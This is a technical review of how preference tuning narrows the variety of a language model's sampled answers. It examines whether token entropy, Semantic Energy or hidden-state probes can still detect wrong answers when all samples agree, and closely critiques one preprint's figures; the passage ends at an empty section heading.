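# Whether hidden-state probes still detect errors when preference tuning makes a model's sampled answers alike

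## Sampling and probing as two ways to spot a wrong answer

Error detection for language models means identifying a model's wrong answers without looking up the right ones. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program uses these probabilities to draw one at random. Wrong answers are as fluent as right ones, so researchers look for evidence beyond the wording. A *sampling-based detector* draws several answers to one question and treats disagreement among them as a sign of error. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right.

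Sampling can help spot a wrong answer only when the model's answers to the same question vary. Preference tuning, part of the training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant, can make those answers more alike. On some questions, the finished model gives the same answer every time, whether it is right or wrong, so counting disagreements can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The activations still differ from question to question, so a probe might be able to, but only experiments can show whether it does.

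### Base and tuned checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights from some point in its training. The *base checkpoint* is saved after pre-training, when the model has learned only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Any later copy is a *tuned checkpoint*. "Tuned" covers several quite different procedures, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

*Supervised fine-tuning* continues next-token training on prompts paired with good replies, often written by people for the purpose. *Preference tuning* uses judgements of which of two answers is better. Its older form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how RLHF turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The developers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on human demonstrations. They then trained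 a second network, the reward model, on people's preferences, so that it gives any reply to a prompt a single number as its score. Finally, they used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to adjust the language model towards replies with high scores. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that this last step also penalises the model for drifting too far from the supervised version, with a coefficient β setting the strength of the penalty.

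*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a shorter method that trains directly on the preference pairs with a cross-entropy loss, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Many developers also add reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a kind of post-training that is not preference tuning. A program decides the reward, for instance by comparing the model's answer to a maths problem with the known solution.

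Rewarding preferred answers can make answers alike for a reason that fits in one formula. RLHF maximises the average reward of the model's answers, minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution over answers has moved from the old one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the distribution that achieves the maximum, by setting the derivative of the objective to zero under the constraint that probabilities sum to one:

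P_new(y | x) = P_old(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the question, y an answer, r the reward of that answer, and Z(x) the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows how to derive the DPO loss by solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the standard model of how likely people are to prefer one answer to another. Z(x) cancels, leaving a loss that contains only the probabilities of the two answers under the new and old models.

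The formula divides the reward by β inside an exponent, so a small gap in reward can become a large gap in probability. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" with Canberra 50% of the time, Sydney 30% and Melbourne 20%, and the reward for Canberra is 0.2 higher than for the other two. With β at 0.2, the odds of Canberra are multiplied by about 2.7 and its probability rises to 73%. With β at 0.05, the factor is about 55 and the probability rises to 98%. In that case, all ten of ten samples would be Canberra about 83% of the time, compared with about 0.1% before tuning. But the formula has no term for truth, so if the reward favoured Sydney by the same 0.2, the probability of Sydney would rise to 96%, and all ten samples would be Sydney about two-thirds of the time.

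Papers differ on how much protection the KL penalty gives. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a single outcome to maximising expected reward itself, which the penalty only opposes. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that the penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that every answer the old model could give keeps some probability. Both can be true. In the Australian example with β at 0.05, Sydney keeps a probability of about one per cent, which satisfies the theorem, but ten samples would usually miss it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more extreme case, using eight randomly generated toy models and an all-or-nothing reward for valid output. At β = 0.02, 99.6 per cent of the output was valid on average and the entropy had fallen close to zero.

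The formula describes an exact optimum, which real training only approximates. It also treats answers as strings of text. Several wordings that all mean Canberra could earn the same reward and all remain in use, so a model's answers can become less varied in meaning while still varying in wording. How much of either kind of variety a model loses in practice has to be measured.

### Semantic entropy and majority agreement

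A detector that counts different strings would count those surviving wordings as disagreement even when the answers mean the same thing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed *semantic entropy* as a remedy in *Semantic Uncertainty*. Their procedure samples several answers, groups them by meaning, and computes the entropy of the distribution over groups. A smaller language model, trained to recognise entailment, puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question.

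In the simplest variant, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call discrete semantic entropy, the probability of a group is the share of the samples that fell into it. If cⱼ of N samples are in group j, then, in the notation of Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*:

SE = −Σⱼ (cⱼ / N) · log(cⱼ / N)

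Suppose ten samples on the Australian question give Canberra five times, Sydney three times and Melbourne twice. With natural logarithms, the three terms are 0.347, 0.361 and 0.322, so the semantic entropy is 1.03. Ten different meanings would give the maximum, 2.30. A 9/1 split gives 0.33, the smallest value above zero that ten samples can produce. If all ten samples agree, the only term is 1 · log 1, so the semantic entropy is zero whether they all say Canberra or all say Sydney.

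Farquhar and colleagues drew their ten samples at temperature 1, which leaves the model's relative token probabilities unchanged, after excluding the least likely tokens. They used these samples only to compute the score. They then marked a separate answer right or wrong, which they had generated at temperature 0.1 to strongly favour the most likely tokens.

A question is *unanimous* if all its sampled answers fall in one meaning group, so the label depends on how well the answers are grouped. Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment model against 300 hand-labelled generations, and it was right on 92.7 per cent of them for one set of questions and 95.5 per cent for another. Farquhar and colleagues describe a failure in which a model gave both "1998" and "1 October 1998" as the date the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and the grouping counted these as two meanings. The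 *single-cluster rate*, the share of questions that are unanimous, therefore means little unless the grouping method is reported with it. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) counts 40 per cent of one benchmark's questions as unanimous when the same model's answers are grouped by overlap of letter pairs, and 79 per cent when they are grouped by similarity of text embeddings.

An older measure of agreement, which doesn't involve entropy, is the share of samples that give the most common answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models write out their reasoning 40 times per question and took a majority vote over the final answers. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They also found that the share of samples in agreement correlates strongly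 with accuracy, and suggested treating a low share as a warning sign. In the Australian example, the share is 0.5 for the 5/3/2 split and 1 when all ten answers agree.

Both measures assume, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) does in its account of majority voting, that wrong lines of reasoning tend to be diverse and to end in random errors. A *self-consistent error*, a wrong answer that the model repeats with the same meaning in every sample, violates this assumption. (The term resembles "self-consistency", the name of Wang and colleagues' voting method.) Farquhar and colleagues, who introduced semantic entropy, never claimed that it catches such errors. They set out to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, as when a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. They exclude errors learned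 from training data, such as common misconceptions, and say that these need separate handling.

### Hidden states and probes

As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a vector for each token, typically a list of thousands of numbers. A *hidden state* is one such vector, at one layer and one token position. A *correctness probe* is a classifier that predicts from a hidden state whether the model's answer is right, and the usual choice is logistic regression, about the simplest classifier there is:

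P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The vector h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each entry of h, and b is a constant. To find w and b, the researcher has the model answer questions with known answers, marks each reply right or wrong, stores its hidden state, and fits w and b to predict the marks from the hidden states. On a new question, the probe needs only one answer from the model. Farquhar and colleagues trained such a probe as a baseline, using the model's final hidden units and 400 training questions from each dataset.

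Two probes that share this formula can still be quite different instruments. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, show the choices involved:

- **Labels.** They marked short answers by word overlap with a reference answer and had GPT-4 mark the long ones. A probe trained on faulty marks learns the faults as well.
- **Layer.** They collected hidden states from all layers, since nobody knows in advance which one carries the most usable signal.
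- **Token position.** They tried the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, and the last token of the answer. At the earlier position the vector cannot depend on which answer the sampling went on to produce, so a probe there can at best predict whether the model tends to fail on such a question.

The same team's main proposal, the *semantic entropy probe*, uses the same classifier but trains it to predict whether semantic entropy is high or low instead of whether the answer is correct.

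*Token entropy* is another score that needs neither repeated samples nor training. It is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, averaged over the tokens of one generated answer, and it measures how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. Liu uses it as the low-compute alternative to sampling.

### Scores on unanimous questions

The usual measure for all these detectors is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a detector scores a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. It is calculated by averaging over every pair of one wrong and one right answer, where a pair counts as 1 if the wrong answer has the more suspect score, 0 if the right one does, and ½ if they tie. A perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score right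 answers as more suspect than wrong ones.

On unanimous questions the discrete semantic entropy is always zero, so every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. Liu reports exactly 0.500 for sampling-based detectors on such questions, which follows from the definition and would hold for any model or dataset. The majority share is likewise always 1. Drawing more samples does not break the tie, because the score stays at zero unless a new sample differs, and then the question is no longer unanimous.

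Some versions of semantic entropy can still rank questions whose sampled answers all agree. The original estimator of Kuhn and colleagues does not rescale the group probabilities to sum to one, so a single group gets a score of −log p, where p is the total probability of the sampled strings, which varies between questions. The main estimator of Farquhar and colleagues does rescale, so it returns zero for a single group. Ciosek and colleagues also use string probabilities, in a Bayesian estimator that is often competitive even when given only one sample, where disagreement is impossible. The Kuhn and Ciosek scores rank unanimous questions by how probable the text was, so for the present purpose they belong with token entropy.

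Two questions that each get unanimous sampled answers still have different hidden states, so a probe almost always gives them different scores. Those differences might follow the topic or length of the question rather than correctness. The probe's AUROC on unanimous questions could be 0.8, 0.5 or lower, and the only way to find out is to measure it on those questions alone.

### What an AUROC over the whole question set leaves out

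Most experiments report one AUROC for a whole question set, which mixes unanimous questions with varied ones, whose samples fall into at least two meaning groups. Little can be inferred from that figure about the unanimous questions, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a model gets 100 questions wrong and 100 right, and 40 of the wrong answers and 60 of the right ones are on unanimous questions. Suppose also that semantic entropy is a weak detector on the varied questions, with an AUROC of 0.6. The 10,000 pairs of one wrong and one right answer then divide as follows.

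| Wrong answer on | Right answer on | Pairs | Average score per pair | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unanimous question | unanimous question | 40 × 60 = 2,400 | 0.5 (tie) | 1,200 |
| varied question | unanimous question | 60 × 60 = 3,600 | 1 (ordered correctly) | 3,600 |
| unanimous question | varied question | 40 × 40 = 1,600 | 0 (ordered wrongly) | 0 |
| varied question | varied question | 60 × 40 = 2,400 | 0.6 | 1,440 |

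The points total 6,240, which gives an AUROC of 0.624. The detector has no power within the unanimous group, although a reader might take this score to mean it has modest power throughout.

Most of its success comes from the mixed pairs. Unanimity is informative here because 40 per cent of the unanimous questions have wrong answers, against 60 per cent of the varied ones. A detector that used only whether a question was unanimous, and guessed otherwise, would reach 0.600. But unanimity cannot help identify the 40 wrong answers among the 100 unanimous questions.

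If tuning makes more questions unanimous, more pairs of right and wrong answers tie. With 80 of the wrong and 90 of the right answers on unanimous questions, and an AUROC of 0.6 on the varied questions as before, sampling's whole-set AUROC drops from 0.624 to 0.552. In the original case, using a probe to break the ties would raise the combined score from 0.624 to 0.672 if the probe's AUROC on the unanimous questions were 0.7, but would leave it unchanged if that AUROC were 0.5. The probe's whole-set AUROC does not show which of these holds, since a probe can score well overall by doing well on varied questions and mixed pairs while guessing on the unanimous ones.

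There are two ways to compare a tuned checkpoint with its base checkpoint. One is to score each checkpoint on its own unanimous questions, but the base checkpoint may have few of these, and they may be unusually easy. The other is to score both on the questions that are unanimous after tuning, using the base checkpoint's own answers, its own correctness labels, and a probe trained on its own hidden states. The two designs can give different results, so researchers need to state which one they used. The question is then whether a probe ranks wrong answers above right ones on the tuned checkpoint's unanimous questions, and how its AUROC there compares with that of a probe on the base checkpoint.

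## How far preference tuning reduces the variety of answers

In a March 2026 preprint, Liu counts the questions on which all sampled answers agree, before and after preference tuning, then scores error detectors on those questions alone. Liu is the only author, and no later version or independent replication seems to have appeared, so the numbers need checking against each other and against other teams' results.

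Most of the experiments use TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite answers based on popular misconceptions, such as "What happens if you eat watermelon seeds?" Liu ran the main analysis on 790 questions and most comparisons between models on the first 200. For each question, a model generated ten answers at temperature 1, normally with a limit of 40 tokens.

A program then grouped the answers by spelling. It split each answer into bigrams (pairs of neighbouring characters) and, for every two answers, divided the number of bigrams they share by the number that occur in either. Two answers that scored 0.4 or more went into the same group. If A matched B and B matched C, all three went into one group, even if A and C had little in common. The models ran in 4-bit versions, which store each weight less precisely to save memory.

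### Single-cluster rates by model and training stage

The table shows the rates Liu found on the 200 questions. Its last column is the average number of groups among the ten answers, so 10 would mean no two answers matched.

| Checkpoint | Post-training | Single-cluster rate | Mean groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B base | none | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B instruct | developers' full pipeline | 28.5% | 3.58 |
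| Mistral-7B base | none | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Mistral-7B SFT | supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Zephyr-7B | supervised fine-tuning, DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | none | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Tulu-3-8B SFT | supervised fine-tuning | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Tulu-3-8B | supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.5% | 9.31 |
| Llama-3.2-3B instruct | developers' full pipeline | 5.5% | 7.27 |
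| Mistral-7B instruct | developers' full pipeline | 1.0% | 7.87 |

Qwen3-14B changed by far the most, from 2 unanimous questions to 57. Its mean semantic entropy fell from 2.16, close to the maximum of 2.30, to 0.83. The comparison covers everything Qwen's developers did between the two checkpoints. They have not released a checkpoint from after supervised fine-tuning alone, so the experiment can't show how much of the change came from preference tuning.

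Zephyr-7B and Tulu-3 have public checkpoints from the intermediate stages. Zephyr's developers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on demonstrations and then applied DPO with about 60,000 preference pairs and β = 0.1. Liu concludes that DPO, not supervised fine-tuning, makes the sampled answers to a question unanimous. The evidence is thin, because no questions had unanimous answers in the base model, three did after supervised fine-tuning and eight did after DPO. Even if those three all stayed unanimous after DPO, an exact test on the five new ones gives p = 0.06. Liu's much smaller p-values are for the number of groups per question, which fell about as much during supervised fine-tuning (by 0.65) as during DPO (by 0.62).

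Tulu-3's answers, by contrast, became slightly more varied in the step after supervised fine-tuning, which combined DPO with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The mean number of answer groups rose from 9.02 to 9.31, nearly back to the base level, and one question had unanimous answers. Liu nevertheless describes DPO as making answers more uniform in both families, to a degree that depends on the training recipe. The dependence on the recipe is clear, but the group counts don't show that Tulu-3's answers became more uniform.

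Among the models in the table, only the tuned Qwen3-14B has enough unanimous questions under this grouping to compare detectors on those questions. Zephyr has eight and Tulu-3 has one, too few for a useful AUROC.

Changing how that model's answers were sampled made little difference. In a test of 50 questions with five samples each, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 lowered the single-cluster rate from 62 to 38 per cent. On the 790 questions, the rate was 46 per cent with three samples and 40 per cent with either seven or ten.

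### How grouping and answer length change the rate

All of Liu's comparisons between checkpoints group answers by spelling, which is a poor guide to meaning. Answers that differ only in the word "not" share most of their bigrams, while paraphrases may share few. On the same 200 answer sets from the tuned Qwen3-14B, the single-cluster rate was 28.5 per cent with bigrams and 71.5 per cent with text embeddings (vectors that represent a text's content). The rate was between 6 and 9 per cent with three entailment models, which group answers the way the original semantic entropy does.

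To find out which grouping was more accurate, Liu took 30 questions whose answers all fell into one embedding group and had an entailment model compare the answers in pairs. On average, only 19 per cent of the pairs entailed each other in both directions, against 9 per cent for 20 questions with several embedding groups. Liu attributes this to answers that make the same main point with different supporting details, so neither strictly entails the other. That is plausible for answers of a sentence or more, but the embeddings may also have merged answers that disagree about the same topic. People would have to read the answers to settle the question, and Liu reports only a few examples of such reading.

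Two embedding models gave different results when used to group the tuned Mistral-7B's sampled answers to 50 questions. One model put all the answers to a question in a single group for 78 per cent of the questions, and the other did so for 92 per cent. Their group counts for individual questions were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.03), though this figure is unreliable because the second model produced more than one group on only four questions. Liu takes the two high totals as independent confirmation, but testing a detector on unanimous questions requires agreement about which questions those are.

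The same Mistral model has a rate of 1 per cent on the 200 questions when its answers are grouped by bigrams. The base checkpoints' rates might also have been much higher if Liu had grouped their answers by embeddings. The rise from 1.0 to 28.5 per cent in Qwen3-14B therefore shows that answers became more alike in wording. Liu reports no embedding or entailment figures for any base checkpoint, so it is unclear how far the answers also became more alike in meaning.

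The bigram rate also depends on answer length. On 50 questions, the tuned Qwen3-14B's rate fell from 32 per cent with a limit of 40 tokens to 10 per cent at 100 and 8 per cent at 200. Longer answers contain more incidental detail, which lowers the bigram overlap even when the main point stays the same, and Liu accepts that part of the drop is mechanical. Short limits can raise the overlap by cutting answers off before they diverge. Liu also reports that five questions stayed unanimous at all three lengths, which can't be right because the 8 per cent rate at 200 tokens amounts to only four questions.

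Two later tables compare unlike things:

- **Length.** Liu sets 79 per cent at 40 tokens beside 33.5 per cent at 200 tokens, both by embeddings. The second figure belongs to the tuned Mistral-7B. The first comes from the main analysis, which evidently used Qwen3-14B, since its results on the 200-question subset are identical to that model's. The drop thus mixes a change of length with a change of model.
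- **Dataset.** The same 79 per cent reappears, now labelled as 100-token answers, beside 58 per cent for the tuned Mistral-7B on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions from Google searches. Liu describes the WebQuestions result as stronger uniformity, although it is the lower figure.

In the abstract, Liu also contrasts the 33.5 per cent with 0 per cent for "the base model". The 0 per cent comes from bigram grouping.

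The bigram results have further inconsistencies. A stricter threshold for calling two answers alike must lower the single-cluster rate. In Liu's appendix the rate falls from 59 per cent at a threshold of 0.2 to 28.7 per cent at 0.6, but the main text reports a rise from 28 per cent at 0.3 to 55 per cent at 0.5. In a separate check on 30 questions, the tuned Mistral-7B's answers had an average bigram similarity of 0.61. Answers that similar should nearly all merge at a threshold of 0.4, yet the table above gives this model 7.87 groups out of ten. Liu doesn't explain the gap. The exact rates therefore deserve little weight, though the direction of the Qwen3-14B result is not in doubt because the effect is very large.

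### Evidence from other teams

Other groups have measured the narrowing in different ways, and they agree that tuned checkpoints usually produce less varied output than base checkpoints. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, used a quantity called the branching factor:

BF = exp(H / N)

H is the entropy of the model's distribution over whole outputs, and N is their length in tokens. A branching factor of 3 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens at each step. The team estimated the branching factor from 50 samples per prompt, for base and tuned versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3, on tasks from exam questions to story writing. Tuning typically made the branching factor two to five times smaller, and at the start of an output it could fall from 12 to 1.2. The study was published in the peer-reviewed journal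 TMLR, according to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which includes a chapter based on it.

The branching factor counts choices of wording as well as content, so it can't show whether answers agree in meaning. A second experiment by Yang and colleagues gives better evidence on that question. The base and tuned versions of Llama-3-70B were almost equally accurate on science and maths exam questions, at 78.0 and 78.5 per cent. But when the team repeatedly resampled one answer per question, the standard deviation of the result was 27.8 for the base version and 16.4 for the tuned one, so the tuned model was more consistent.

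Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) provide the closest check on Liu's main result in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. They drew 16 answers to each of 817 TruthfulQA questions from Olmo 3 7B, whose developers published a checkpoint after every training stage. Its two versions share a base checkpoint, but Instruct answers directly, while Think first writes out its reasoning. The team removed this reasoning, then computed the average distance between the embeddings of the answers to each question, where 0 means that all answers have the same embedding.

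| Stage | Instruct | Think |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.353 | 0.353 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.327 | 0.119 |
| After DPO | 0.158 | 0.074 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.115 | 0.075 |

In the Instruct version, about 70 per cent of the total loss of variety comes from DPO, which fits Liu's account. In the Think version, more than 80 per cent comes from supervised fine-tuning, which left DPO little to remove. Karouzos and colleagues connect the difference to the training data, since the Think demonstrations came from only two other models and the Instruct demonstrations came from a broader range. The Instruct version started from the Think checkpoint taken after supervised fine-tuning, and its own fine-tuning restored most of the lost variety. The researchers also applied reinforcement learning to the base checkpoint without the other two stages, and this kept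 93 per cent of the base model's variety on average over 15 tasks.

In open-ended writing, too, no single tuning stage consistently reduces variety the most. Yang and colleagues measured stories written by OLMo-2. In the 7B version, supervised fine-tuning cut the branching factor by 42 per cent and DPO cut it by 21 per cent. In the 13B version, DPO cut it by 26 per cent and supervised fine-tuning by 15 per cent. In another series of checkpoints, supervised fine-tuning lowered it from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO then lowered it only to 2.17. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that variety fell at each stage of tuning OLMo-2-7B, including the final reinforcement learning, in three preregistered comparisons. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared only base and fully tuned checkpoints, but covered Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama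 3 models from 1 to 70 billion. The semantic entropy of their stories dropped substantially after tuning and was generally lower in the larger tuned models.

Preference tuning often makes a model's answers less varied, but other training stages can too, and in some models preference tuning is not the main cause. If a tuned checkpoint gives similar answers, that alone is not evidence that preference tuning made them similar.

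In the Olmo 3 study, as in Liu's, answers look more uniform when measured by embeddings than by entailment, which may help explain Liu's conflicting groupings. Across the study's 15 tasks, the variety of wording held steady or increased after tuning while embedding distances shrank, so the models were phrasing similar content in new ways. Scores from an entailment model also fell on most tasks, but less consistently, and the team concludes that the tuned models still make logically distinct claims.

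On maths problems, Karouzos and colleagues attribute roughly 40 per cent of the loss of variety to the removal of wrong answers and the rest to right answers becoming more alike. On TruthfulQA, however, the most common of the 16 sampled answers was correct less often than a single answer generated by always choosing the most likely next token. The researchers attribute this to the models converging on the misconception that each question tests. If so, when sampled answers agree on this benchmark, they are often wrong.

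### Token entropy on unanimous questions

Liu compared detectors on all 790 questions and separately on the 40 per cent whose sampled answers all counted as the same when compared by bigrams. A small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, graded the answers and marked 45 per cent of them wrong.

| Score | All questions | Unanimous | Varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.599 | 0.603 | 0.587 |
| Semantic entropy (bigrams) | 0.548 | 0.500 | 0.572 |

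The 0.500 holds by definition, so only the 0.603 for token entropy is informative. It is better than guessing but weak. Liu gives no confidence interval, but a standard approximation gives a range of about 0.54 to 0.67, assuming the 316 unanimous questions have the same share of wrong answers as the whole set. On the larger group of questions judged unanimous by embeddings, token entropy scored 0.593.

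Over the whole set, a detector that measures how far five samples differ from the main answer scored 0.588, statistically indistinguishable from token entropy. Semantic entropy scored 0.542 with embeddings, and 0.50 to 0.51 with entailment models on the 200 questions. Sampling did better on the tuned Mistral-7B, whose answers were less uniform. With answers of up to 200 tokens from that model, semantic entropy scored 0.625 with bigrams and 0.639 with entailment.

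Token entropy can differ between two questions even when all ten sampled answers agree on each, because it is calculated from the model's probabilities, which ten samples only roughly estimate. Suppose the model gives Canberra a probability of 98 per cent and Sydney and Melbourne 1 per cent each. On another question, it gives one answer 99.9 per cent and splits the rest equally between two others. Ten samples would all agree 82 per cent of the time on the first question and 99 per cent of the time on the second. If each answer is a single token, the token entropy is 0.112 for the first question and 0.009 for the second, so a detector can still rank them.

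That ranking may not follow correctness. Token entropy also rises when the model splits probability between two phrasings of the same answer, and it stays low when the model has firmly learned a misconception from its training data. Liu divided TruthfulQA into 24 categories and found that token entropy was useful in 12 of them, with an AUROC of 0.658. In the other 12, the AUROC was 0.395, worse than guessing. Liu acknowledges that sorting the categories after seeing the results could exaggerate this split.

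Liu explains the surviving signal by arguing that DPO suppresses differences between answers much more than uncertainty about single tokens. The evidence comes from the Zephyr chain, where mean token entropy fell from 1.175 in the base checkpoint to 1.055 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.776 after DPO, which is 66 per cent of the base value. The mean semantic entropy of the samples fell from 2.170 to 1.897, or 87 per cent of the base value. Token entropy fell by the larger proportion, so these figures do not show the contrast that Liu draws from them, although semantic entropy started close to its ceiling, which may hide some of the loss.

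The 0.603 also depends on how the answers were marked. The judge model agreed with TruthfulQA's reference answers in 77 per cent of the clear cases that Liu checked, and random marking errors would pull any AUROC towards 0.5. Elsewhere in the preprint, token entropy scores 0.571 on the 790 questions when answers are marked by word overlap, and 0.490 for Qwen3-14B in a comparison of three models. On 200 TruthfulQA questions, adding token entropy to a predictor that already used answer length did not significantly improve it (p = 0.38), though Liu also describes length as nearly useless on this benchmark. On the maths problems of GSM8K, token entropy reached 0.724 and length alone 0.849. Liu reports no single-cluster rate for GSM8K, so those scores don't show how either measure performs on unanimous questions.

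### Semantic Energy

*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a second score that can rank unanimous questions. The score uses *logits*, the raw numbers that a model computes for every possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between logits. With only two candidate tokens, logits of 10 and 8 give probabilities of 88 and 12 per cent, and so do logits of 5 and 3. The researchers argue that the overall size of the logits, which the conversion discards, carries information because logits tend to be higher on material that the model knows well from training.

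Their method samples several answers and groups them by meaning, as semantic entropy does. For each answer it takes the average of the negative logits of the tokens that the model chose. It then adds up these averages within a group and divides by the total number of samples n:

U = (1/n) · Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) · Σₜ (−zᵢₜ)

Here i runs over the answers in the group, Tᵢ is the length of answer i in tokens, and zᵢₜ is the logit of its token t. A higher U means a more suspect answer. When all samples fall in one group, U is the average over all of them, and it still varies between questions.

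Ma and colleagues tested the score on two tuned models, with one Chinese and one English question set, and reported the AUROC for unanimous questions separately:

| Model | Chinese SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.667 | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | 0.589 | 0.658 |

Semantic Energy's average score is 0.634, or 13 percentage points above the 0.500 expected from guessing. Liu misreads that gain as 13 per cent of 0.500 and so reports the score as about 0.565, which makes token entropy look better at 0.603. The two methods can't be ranked from these studies, because the studies used different models and questions, and Ma and colleagues compared Semantic Energy only with semantic entropy. Their other figures imply that between 14 and 44 per cent of the unanimous questions had wrong answers, so a detector that works on such questions would have many errors to find.

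Token entropy's result need not apply to Semantic Energy, although Liu also argues that it must because all logit-based scores rank unanimous questions identically. In the example with logits of 10 and 8, the two pairs have the same entropy but different energies. Ma and colleagues caution that training never directly fixes the overall level of the logits, so any meaning in that level is a by-product of how the network was initialised and regularised.

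A model computes its logits from the hidden state of its last layer, so any information that lets token entropy or Semantic Energy separate some right answers from wrong ones is also present in the hidden states. A probe might detect it there, perhaps along with information that never reaches the logits. Liu ran no experiments with hidden-state probes and lists a comparison with semantic entropy probes and two other hidden-state methods, HALT and HalluShift, as future work. Liu does quote AUROCs of 0.877 for HALT and 0.899 for HalluShift, but these are overall scores from experiments with other models and data, so they can't be compared with the 0.603 on unanimous questions.

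## Whether disagreement between samples was informative before tuning

Disagreement between samples may not have helped to detect errors even before tuning removed it. In Liu's experiment, the answers from the Qwen3-14B base checkpoint had a mean semantic entropy of 2.16, against a maximum of 2.30. A question scores 2.16 when two of its ten answers match and the other eight all differ from them and from each other, so the typical question had about one matching pair.

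With a mean this high, scores cannot have differed much between most questions. At most about 11 per cent of questions could have scored below 1.0, even if all the others scored the maximum of 2.30. A detector depends on such differences, and if every question scored 2.30, the AUROC would be 0.5, just as on unanimous questions. The fall from 2.16 to 0.83 after tuning means that the answers became less varied, but it removed information about errors only if the base checkpoint's samples had disagreed more often when it was wrong.

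### Why base checkpoints look so varied

Liu's bigram grouping often counts differences that are only in the wording as differences in meaning. In lower case, "Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" share 7 of 31 distinct bigrams, a score of 0.23, which is below the threshold of 0.4, so they count as two meanings. The full sentences naming Canberra and Sydney share 26 of 37 and score 0.70, so a right and a wrong answer count as one meaning. The method therefore rates a model as varied if it switches between single words and full sentences and as uniform if it always uses the same sentence pattern, almost regardless of the content.

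Base checkpoints also tend to keep writing after they have answered. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) note in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* that these models often write further questions until they reach the length limit. If samples are grouped by everything the model wrote, two that both begin with "Canberra" can end up in different groups because of what follows. Moore and colleagues avoided this by having models close the answer with a brace, so they could score the text before it separately.

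The prompt also affects how informative a base checkpoint's disagreement is. In its training text, a bare question could begin a quiz, a forum thread or an article. A *few-shot prompt* puts several solved examples before the question to show the model which kind of text to produce. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) gave base checkpoints four examples with answers of one or two words, such as "Saturn" for a planet with rings. Short answers leave less room for rewording and rambling, so any remaining disagreement is more likely to be about the facts.

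### Variety, calibration and ranking

Tuning can change how varied the sampled answers are, how well they are *calibrated*, and how well disagreement ranks wrong answers above right ones. Calibration here means that the share of samples giving the most common answer matches how often that answer is right. For example, among questions where 70 per cent of the samples agree, the most common answer should be right 70 per cent of the time.

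These properties don't always occur together, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a model's most common answer is right on 45 of 50 easy questions and 25 of 50 hard ones. The table gives four possibilities for the share of samples that agree with that answer.

| Agreement on easy questions | Agreement on hard questions | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | yes | 0.74 |
| 70% | 70% | yes | 0.50 |
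| 99% | 90% | no | 0.74 |
| 100% | 100% | no | 0.50 |

If agreement is 70 per cent on every question, the model is calibrated because 70 of its 100 answers are right, but agreement can't distinguish one question from another. With 99 per cent agreement on easy questions and 90 per cent on hard ones, the model is overconfident, yet agreement ranks errors as well as it did at 90 and 50. But that ranking is hard to recover from a few samples, because ten samples would all agree on 90 per cent of the easy questions and 35 per cent of the hard ones, which creates many ties.

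A drop in variety or calibration after tuning therefore doesn't prove that the ranking got worse. Good calibration in a base checkpoint is more informative, because if a model is perfectly calibrated and its agreement varies between questions, agreement must rank errors better than chance.

### Calibration before and after tuning

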